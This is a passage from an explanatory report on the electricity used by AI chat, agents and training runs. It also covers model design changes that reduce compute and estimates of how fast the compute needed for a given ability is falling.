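Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* tries to reduce this uncertainty by matching each closed model to open models that perform similarly. Its researchers metered the open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. According to VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, the method gives 2.8 Wh for a typical chat with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 0.08 Wh for one with the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the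 models are matched. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to requests for comment on the figures. The dashboard's default PUE of 1.45 is also a third higher than the 1.09 that Google reports for its own data centers.

Measuring energy use on a provider's own servers avoids guesswork, but only the provider can do it. Google is the only large provider to have published such a measurement with its method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but did not say what this figure covers.

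The three approaches agree fairly well when they describe the same thing. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh because they covered models of very different sizes and some of them were old. Five estimates for either the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini or a typical large commercial system ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Three of the five are calculations and one is Altman's unexplained figure, so the agreement depends heavily on Google's measurement.

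### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used by text prompts in the Gemini app. They listed every model behind the app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran them. For each machine, they recorded the power at its power supply, how long it was reserved for a model, and how much of that time it was idle. They then added the data center's overhead and divided the total energy over a day or longer by the number of prompts in that period.

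For May 2025, the median was 0.24 Wh per prompt, which is less than a television uses in nine seconds. Google also calculated the figure by a narrower method, like the one that many outside studies use:

| Part of the system | Full accounting (Wh) | Share | Narrow accounting (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators (the chips that run the model) | 0.14 | 58% | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 24% | not counted |
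| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 | 10% | not counted |
| Data center overhead | 0.02 | 8% | not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 100% | 0.10 |

The narrow method counts only the accelerators, which lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh. It also uses data only from the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers, which lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. Multiplying a narrow figure by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full total to its accelerator energy, corrects only part of the gap. Bahi tried this on Google's narrow figure and got 0.17 Wh, still more than a quarter too low, because the correction restores the missing parts of the system but doesn't account for ordinary machines being less busy than the best ones.

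Google reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh at the start. It attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier.

The 33-fold figure does not show that the same model, or an equally good answer, now needs 33 times less energy. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported as its median the average for whichever model handled the middle prompt. If Google moved more than half of its prompts to a smaller model, the median would drop even if no model had become more efficient. Google lists smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, such as Gemini Flash, among the reasons for the fall. The paper doesn't measure whether users were as satisfied with the smaller models' answers, though they may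 well have been.

### Objections to Google's figure

The median can hide the energy used by a small number of very demanding requests. If 60% of prompts go to a model averaging 0.2 Wh and 40% go to one averaging 3 Wh, the median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, but the true average is 1.32 Wh. Google argues that a few little-used models and very long prompts would swing the average from month to month, so the median better describes a typical user's prompt. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton finds this choice justified but would like Google to publish the energy use of the most demanding prompts and energy use per token.

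The choice between median and average matters more for anyone planning power supplies, who needs the total and therefore the average. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query, but they also estimate that a billion such queries a day would use 0.73 GWh. Without the 31% they add for idle capacity, networking and uneven demand, the average is about 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median.

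Google measured only text prompts in the Gemini app. Its figure leaves out images and video, the AI answers in Google Search, and the models that Google sells to other companies. Google doesn't claim that the figure covers these, but readers often take it as the footprint of all of Google's AI. Bahi's estimates are about 1.2 Wh for a generated image and about 124 Wh for a short video clip, though the video estimates range from 4 to 944 Wh.

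Google also excludes training, which it leaves to future work. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is roughly twice the usual estimates for the answer alone, so leaving out training probably makes the figure for an ordinary chat too low by a factor of about two.

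The carbon figure is more contested. Google reports 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt, using an emission factor of 94 grams per kWh that credits the company for the clean power it buys. Without that credit, its factor for 2024 was 345 grams, which would raise the total to about 0.09 grams per prompt. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, the founder of Digiconomist, both think Google should have published the figure without the credit. Mytton considers Google's method defensible for a global fleet, but says leaving out the other figure makes it easy for critics to accuse the company of hiding emissions.

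Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters of water per prompt covers only the water that evaporates while cooling its data centers. According to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that TechRadar cites, generating the electricity for American data centers in 2023 took about 12 times as much water as cooling them. If that ratio held for Google, a prompt would use about 3.4 milliliters in total. Google contrasted its figure with an estimate of up to 50 milliliters from Ren's research, but Ren says his figure included the power plants' water, so the two were not comparable. Ren's estimate was also for medium-length answers from GPT-3, a much older model. Google says that it counts what it controls and that water consumed on site best reflects its effect on local supplies.

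### Reasoning and agents

Most of the published figures describe short chats, but people increasingly use models for longer work. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Yang and Armour compared 44 set-ups with reasoning on and off, using the same model and hardware. Reasoning raised the energy 3.7-fold on average and the test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. Eight of the 44 scored lower with reasoning on, partly because more of their answers ran past the length limit. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, lengthening the typical answer from 300 to 5,000 tokens raised the median energy from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh.

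The highest estimates also assume long inputs. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 request with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a high level of reasoning.

Agents use energy mainly to reprocess their own history, although the server can cache most of the earlier results and reuse them. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has 68,000 tokens of input, of which 63,000 are already cached, and 247 tokens of output. A typical chat request has about 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output.

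The energy an agent uses depends heavily on how much energy it takes to reuse a cached token, which no provider discloses. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates this from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a ChatGPT query with about 100,000 input tokens. It divides the energy between input and output using Anthropic's prices, which are five times higher for output, and assumes that a cached token uses a tenth of the energy of a new input token, again based on the prices. The resulting estimates are 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens.

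With these factors, the median Copilot request would take about 4.9 Wh, half of it for cached tokens. If a cached token used 1% of the energy of a new one, the request would take about 2.7 Wh, and at 25% it would take 8.6 Wh. Without any cache, it would take about 27 Wh.

Couch applied the factors to the logs of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session had 24 requests and about 592,000 tokens. He estimated that it used 41 Wh and that a typical working day used about 1,300 Wh. He calls this napkin math. Prices also reflect business strategy as well as energy.

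In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe made a similar estimate for his own use of Claude Code. Over eight weeks in mid-2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 requests to the model. The model processed 3.2 billion tokens, about 96% of them from the cache. Using three published sets of energy factors, including Couch's, he estimated a total of about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330, or about 150 Wh per prompt. Counting the prompts as ordinary chat messages would have given a total of 0.3 kWh.

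Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's, almost entirely because it processed more tokens. His sessions processed around ten million tokens, so they used about 60 Wh per million tokens, compared with 69 Wh for Couch. But the two estimates share some assumptions, so their agreement doesn't confirm the energy per token.

Researchers have measured the energy use of agents only with open models, which used much less. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small model running on consumer devices used about 3 Wh on a coding task that it failed to finish, over as many as 50 to 60 requests. A failed attempt to answer a question by searching the web used 0.35 Wh. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, each step of the coding agent tended to use more energy than the one before, because the steps took longer while the server's power hardly changed.

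The 3 Wh figure is lower than the 150 Wh figure mostly because it covers smaller models and shorter jobs. The CLEER estimates fall between the two. According to VTC News, they put a session of one to two hours at 76.2 Wh with Claude Fable 5 and 5.3 Wh with Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates assume the same number of tokens for every model, although smaller models often need more to finish a job.

Bahi's reference values show how much the energy depends on the kind of use, and how thin the evidence becomes for the most demanding kinds:

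| Use | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Evidence behind the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Seven estimates, including Google's measurement |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | Three estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Ten estimates, nine of them from one study |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | Hausfather's logs |
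| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | Hausfather's and Couch's logs |

### The electricity of a training run

Training does not need a count of tokens per second, because the GPU-hours already include the speed. The electricity is

GPU-hours ÷ GPUs per server × server power × PUE.

DeepSeek-V3's training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 348,500 server-hours at eight chips per server. If each server drew the full 10.2 kW of an H100 server and the PUE was 1.1, the run used about 3.9 GWh. At 70% of full power, it would have used 2.7 GWh. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so the run took as much electricity as 260 to 370 households use in a year.

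An older estimate for GPT-4 provides a check on the DeepSeek calculation. NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* reports 50 GWh, from a Stanford University review. Spread over 60 million GPU-hours (25,000 A100 chips for 100 days), that is 0.83 kW per chip, including the rest of the server and the building. The DeepSeek calculation gives 1.4 kW per chip at full power. The two figures are consistent because each is about twice the chip's rated power, which is 400 watts for the A100 and 700 watts for the H100.

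Serving a popular product soon uses more electricity than training did. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh. At that rate, serving would match the electricity used to train DeepSeek-V3 in four or five days, and GPT-4 in a little over two months. If a tenth of the queries need long reasoning, the daily estimate rises to 1.7 GWh, and the times fall to about two days and one month. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025.

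By contrast, a small developer serving a million queries a day at the same energy per query would take 10 to 15 years to use as much electricity as DeepSeek-V3's training did.

These comparisons cover only the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of DeepSeek, and electricity use was proportional to cost, developing the model took at least 11 to 16 GWh, as much as serving a billion ordinary queries a day for two to three weeks. At Hausfather's 150 Wh per agent prompt, about 100 million prompts would use the same amount.

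## Design changes that reduce compute and energy

A popular model soon uses more electricity answering users than it used in training, so developers now design models to be efficient to run as well as to train. A design change can reduce the number of operations, the memory a model occupies, or the data moved between memory and the chips' arithmetic units, but reducing one often increases another. Developers of closed models publish little about their designs, so most evidence comes from companies that release open-weight models, especially DeepSeek. These companies mostly report savings in operations and bytes rather than joules, and often compare their new models with their own older ones.

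### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, nearly every layer has its own experts. A small set of trained parameters, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. In each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router picks 6 of 384 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token, according to DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

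DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. At six operations per active parameter, training on one token takes about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP. A conventional model of the same size uses all its parameters for each token and would take 4.0 × 10^12 FLOP, eighteen times as much. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of that size would probably be more capable than DeepSeek-V3, and a fair comparison would use a smaller one of equal ability.

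Most newer models activate an even smaller share:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 743 | 40 | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
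| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 49 | 4.7% |

The figures for Kimi and GLM come from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models. The Large 3 figures come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), and the Large 4 figures come from Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a different figure for Large 4's active parameters, 52 billion.

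A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but no memory, since any token may need any expert. Even after compression, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 610 GB, and the company specifies four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips just to start it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can keep some of its parameters in cheaper memory. Besides the 552 billion parameters in the table, it has 196 billion in lookup tables indexed by runs of two to four tokens. The model needs only a few entries for each token, so the lookup tables can stay in the server's ordinary memory.

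The experts also have to exchange data, which slowed DeepSeek-V3's training. For V4, DeepSeek wrote software that processes the experts in small waves, so the chips can compute one wave while the data for the next arrives. This software ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. Training also became less stable, with repeated jumps in the error that DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This made each training step about 20% slower, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump.

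### Attention and the memory of past tokens

In the attention step, each layer compares the current token with earlier ones and takes information from those that matter most. For every earlier token in every layer, the KV cache stores two lists of numbers, a key for the comparison and a value that holds the information. *SARA* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this cache in GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 4.7 MB per token, or 9.7 GB for a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

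One solution is to make each entry smaller. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, stores one short vector per token and expands it into keys and values when a layer needs them. Moonshot's Kimi-VL uses this method with 576 numbers per token in each layer, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). At that size, a 60-layer model would store about 69 kB per token, roughly a seventieth of GPT-3's figure.

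*Sparse attention* instead reduces the arithmetic of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. It was the only architectural change in DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek produced by continuing to train an earlier model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that a small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the full comparison covers only the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still has to scan the whole text, but *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that this takes modest compute because the indexer compares much shorter vectors. The cache does not shrink, because a later token might need any of the entries.

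DeepSeek-V4 reduces the work of attention by merging neighboring tokens. About half of its layers combine every four tokens into one entry and read only the highest-scoring entries, 512 in V4-Flash. The other layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer stores 250,000 entries and the second about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. V4-Flash uses 10% as many operations and 7% as much cache. The saving in operations is smaller for short texts because attention is a minor part of the work there.

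*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also shares the cache between layers. Only four of its 40 layers store entries for distant tokens, and the other layers that read distant text reuse them. Each entry has 512 numbers plus a 128-number key for the indexer. At four bits per number, plus the scaling factors that the format requires, an entry takes 356 bytes. Three of the four layers merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth stores one entry per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token in total. This gives 890 bytes per token, matching the report's figure. A million tokens take 0.89 GB, compared with 4.7 TB in GPT-3's design.

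Some layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 and in Moonshot's Kimi-Linear use *linear attention*. These layers update a fixed-size summary with each token instead of storing an entry for every past token, so their memory use stays constant as the text grows. A fixed-size summary eventually loses detail, so developers usually combine these layers with a few that store an entry for each token.

Compression may also lose information that the model needs later. DeepSeek concedes that V4.1-Flash could perform worse in untested cases if the indexer picks the wrong entries. Its published tests show no such drop in performance. On LongBench-V2, a test with long documents, the pretrained versions of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash scored 40.2, 44.7 and 45.2. But DeepSeek also added more long documents to the training data for V4, so the scores do not isolate the effect of compression.

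### Lower-precision arithmetic

DeepSeek-V3 did much of its arithmetic in eight bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores the parameters of its experts in four bits, which halves the memory they take up and the traffic needed to fetch them. This doesn't yet speed up the multiplications, because current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

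A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so the format stores a shared scaling factor for each small group of numbers. DeepSeek also trains the model to tolerate the rounding. The training program keeps a precise copy of each parameter, uses a rounded version in calculations, and applies each training update to the precise copy. Developers can instead round a model after training, as Mistral did with a version of Large 3. According to NVIDIA, this version compresses only the experts.

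The savings have limits. DeepSeek kept eight bits for the cache of the most recent tokens because rounding that part harmed the model more. Lautier mentions versions of Mistral Large 4 that other developers have compressed to 233 GB, about one bit per parameter, but nobody has published a measurement of how much quality they lose.

### Chips and memory bandwidth

Successive chips have improved faster in arithmetic than in the speed at which they read their own memory, known as memory bandwidth. Nvidia's published specifications show this for three generations:

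| Chip (year announced) | Sixteen-bit operations per second | Rated power | Operations per joule | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.31 × 10^15 | 400 W | 0.8 × 10^12 | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 0.99 × 10^15 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3.35 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10^12 | about 8 TB/s |

The B200 does about seven times as much arithmetic per second as the A100 and nearly three times as much per joule, but it reads memory only four times as fast. Epoch AI found in 2024 that, over a longer period, operations per joule on leading chips were rising by about 40% a year and operations per dollar by about 30%. At those rates, operations per joule double in about two years and operations per dollar in a little over two and a half.

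Generating text uses little of the extra arithmetic capacity. To generate one token for one user, DeepSeek-V4-Pro must read its 49 billion active parameters from memory, about 25 GB at four bits each. A B200 takes about 3 milliseconds to read that much data and about 0.04 milliseconds to do the roughly 10^11 operations on it, so its arithmetic units would be idle almost 99% of the time. The whole model needs several chips, but the proportion is the same. A chip still draws much of its full power while waiting for memory, so the idle time wastes energy as well as money.

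Batching lets many users share each parameter the chip fetches from memory, but a mixture of experts makes this harder because different tokens need different experts. In V4-Pro, each token goes to 6 of the 384 experts in a layer, or one in 64. In a batch of 64 tokens, each expert therefore receives only one token on average, and there is little sharing. Giving each expert an average of 64 tokens takes a batch of 4,096. Batching doesn't reduce cache reads, because each user has a different cache. At the 69 kB per token in the earlier example, the chip would have to read 6.9 GB of cache for every new token it generates for a user with 100,000 tokens of history. Compressed and sparse attention therefore reduce the data read from memory, as well as memory use and arithmetic.

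### Predicting several tokens at once

A model can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by predicting tokens further ahead. DeepSeek-V3 and V4 have an extra module that predicts the token after the next one. In training, this gives the model a second prediction to learn from at each point in the text. In serving, the main model checks the module's guess while producing the next token, so a correct guess yields two tokens from one reading of the parameters. DeepSeek reported that 85 to 90% of these guesses were right for V3 and that the module made text generation about 1.8 times as fast.

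This method, speculative decoding, does not have to change the quality of the answer, because the main model rejects any guess that does not fit its own predictions. Rejected guesses do waste arithmetic. Suppose a small module guesses five tokens ahead, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if those before it were. The main model processes six tokens per round to produce an average of 3.7. It therefore does about 60% more arithmetic per finished token but reads its parameters far less often.

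That exchange is worthwhile when the chips would otherwise be waiting for memory, and much less so on a busy server. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore estimates how likely each of its five guesses is to be accepted and checks more or fewer of them depending on the load. DeepSeek trains the guessing module after pretraining, with the main model's parameters fixed, so the module no longer helps pretraining.

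### Separating reading from writing

Before it answers, a model has to read the prompt and build the cache. It can process thousands of prompt tokens at the same time, so it uses each fetched parameter many times. Reading speed therefore depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic, while writing speed usually depends on memory bandwidth. If the same chips do both jobs, one user's long prompt can delay the answers other users are receiving. Providers can instead use separate groups of chips for reading and writing, and adjust the size of each to demand.

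The first group then has to send the cache to the second, so a smaller cache makes the split easier. For a prompt of 68,000 tokens, the median in GitHub Copilot, the cache would take 4.7 GB at 69 kB per token but about 60 MB at 890 bytes per token. *SARA* argues that newer attention designs have shrunk caches enough to send them between data centers.

V4.1-Flash uses fewer parameters to read the prompt than to write the answer. All but the last 128 prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, and the model derives the upper layers' cache from the output of the twentieth. Reading therefore takes 8 billion active parameters per token, and writing takes 16 billion. The median Copilot request has 5,000 new input tokens and a 247-token answer. At two operations per parameter, reading takes 8 × 10^13 FLOP and writing takes 0.8 × 10^13. Reading would take 16 × 10^13 FLOP if every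 prompt token used 16 billion parameters, so the design cuts the compute for the whole request by almost half. It would save very little on a short question with a long answer.

### Sending easy requests to smaller models

A provider can also use a small model for easy requests and a large one for the rest, as Google does in the Gemini app. If V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, handles 80% of requests and V4-Pro, with 49 billion, handles 20%, the average is 20 billion active parameters per request, or 41% of V4-Pro's count. If V4-Flash fails on a tenth of all requests and V4-Pro has to repeat them, the average rises to 25 billion, or 51%. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on several agent tests but trails it on harder ones, so the savings depend on recognizing the hard requests in advance.

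Routing works less well in the middle of a long task, because one model cannot normally use another's cache. If an agent switches models after 60,000 tokens, the new model has to read all of them again. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* describes an attempt to avoid this by converting one model's cache into a form another can use. Even a small model that only sorts requests has to read the prompt, so V4 does some of that sorting with its main model, which reuses the cache it has already built.

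A single model can also vary its effort. V4.1-Flash accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100. DeepSeek trained it to follow the setting through reinforcement learning that penalized long reasoning more heavily at low settings. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings of 60 to 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the maximum number of tokens.

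### Better data, distillation and reinforcement learning

The techniques above mostly reduce the compute and energy a given model needs. Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger pretraining run. One way is to use better data, since a token that repeats what the model has already learned takes as much computation as one that adds something new. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek removed text generated by weaker models and poor machine translations, which it regards as hidden duplicates, and added more recent code.

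Training compute, estimated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens, was about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Flash and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. V4-Flash still outscored V3.2, a descendant of V3, on 17 of 24 tests of the pretrained models. DeepSeek credits the data, the architecture and better training methods together, and the tests don't show how much each contributed. V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24. V4-Pro leads on 12 of the 16 tests they share, though often narrowly, so DeepSeek's claim that the pretrained V4.1-Flash is fully on par with V4-Pro is a little too strong.

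Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can also supply its probability for every token in the vocabulary, including the plausible alternatives. At each point, DeepSeek's version minimizes

Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)),

where *q*(*x*) is the student's probability for token *x*, *p*(*x*) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two agree. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51, mostly because the student overrates the token that the teacher considers unlikely.

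In simple distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek instead has the student write the text and the teacher assess it token by token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them all into one model. V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teachers. Training the teachers also takes compute. A developer that learns from a rival's model usually sees only its text, not the full probabilities.

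Reinforcement learning can add abilities that were rare or missing in the pretraining text. DeepSeek used standard reinforcement learning methods for V4.1-Flash and attributes "essentially all" of the gains from this stage to sets of tasks that were larger, more varied and easier to check, many of them built by AI models. On DeepSWE, a test of software work, V4-Flash scored 54.4, V4-Pro 62.7 and V4.1-Flash 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult command-line work, the same models scored 7.0, 12.4 and 31.2.

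Knowledge improved much less. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 39.1 and V4-Pro 42.7. DeepSeek says that pretraining largely determines such scores. An outside comparison also found V4.1-Flash further behind than its software scores would suggest. In a test of finding errors in mathematical papers, *K2-Horizon* reports that it found 33.5%, compared with 51.5% for GLM-5.3 and 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash was also large in scale, with millions of simulated computers running at once.

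### How the savings combine

Savings multiply when each affects a different factor of the same quantity. The size of a cache per token is the bytes per entry times the entries per layer times the number of layers that store them, and V4.1-Flash reduces all three. Similarly, halving a model's active parameters and using chips that do twice as much computation per joule cuts the electricity for training to a quarter, if the chips stay equally busy.

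Other savings overlap because they remove the same waste. Batching and speculative decoding both use idle arithmetic units, so speculative decoding helps less on a server with full batches. Caching also overlaps with methods that reduce the compute needed to read a prompt. V4.1-Flash's shortcut would save about 10^15 FLOP on the median Copilot prompt if the model had to read all 68,000 tokens, but the cache already covers 63,000 of them, so the shortcut saves less than a tenth of that.

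Some gains appear only at large scale. A provider needs thousands of simultaneous tokens to keep every expert in use, and enough traffic to occupy separate groups of chips for reading and writing. A developer that wants to distill 40 teachers into one model must first train or obtain them. Smaller companies can still use many of the other design changes, since compressed attention and four-bit parameters come with the model, and DeepSeek has released its software for processing experts in waves.

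## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

Better designs, cleaner data and new training methods all reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Researchers try to express their combined effect as a single rate, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

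### Turning models into a rate

The most direct method is to choose a fixed level of performance, such as a test score, and list the models that reached it with their release dates and training compute. Researchers keep each model that used less compute than all the earlier ones, then fit a line to compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the rate at which the required compute is falling.

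Suppose a model first reaches some score with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 16 months later another model matches it with 2 × 10^24. The compute has halved twice, or once every eight months. A halving time of *h* months converts into a yearly factor of

2^(12/*h*).

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. At that rate, matching a result three years later takes about 1/23 of the original compute. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, matching the result after three years takes 1/1,000 of the original.

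The direct method needs compute figures for several models at the same level, and developers rarely disclose that many. Researchers can instead fit one equation to models of every level. They assume that performance depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer with ten times the compute of the base year and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Any improvement that growth in physical compute cannot explain then counts as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity growth the same way. The unexplained improvement also includes gains from cleaner data, text written by a stronger model, and practice on the test questions, all of which raise scores without adding operations to the count.

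### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

Most researchers start from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold drop per year (1.8 to 5.3). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the halving time more exactly as 8.4 months, and lists nine months for image recognition.

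Epoch AI attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to extra compute and data, and 5 to 40% to new algorithms. The largest algorithmic advance was the Transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all current language models use, which was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The Chinchilla rule, under which developers train on more text per parameter, was worth 8 to 16 months.

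The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. The equation also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one date, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption alone could have made the rate as much as nine times too high, according to an estimate by another researcher, Parker Whitfill. Ho also gives a newer interval, based on updated data, of 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

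### Gains that grow with scale

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind that gain. They trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together cut compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain.

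They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

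| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Earlier scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that save the same share at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.1 a year in total. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer accounts for 72% of this decline, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88%.

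If an invention saves more compute at larger scales, a study can record algorithmic progress in years when nobody invented anything. In a hypothetical example from Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A researcher who compares models over those years would find a tenfold algorithmic gain, even if every developer had used the same Transformer throughout.

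The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same models would have a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly growth. Developers already use Transformers, so the second comparison is closer to their situation when they estimate what next year's methods will bring. Small developers also gained far less from the period's inventions. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar time.

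These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale at which the 352-fold saving applies, and researchers have spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large runs. Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything, because models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

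### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

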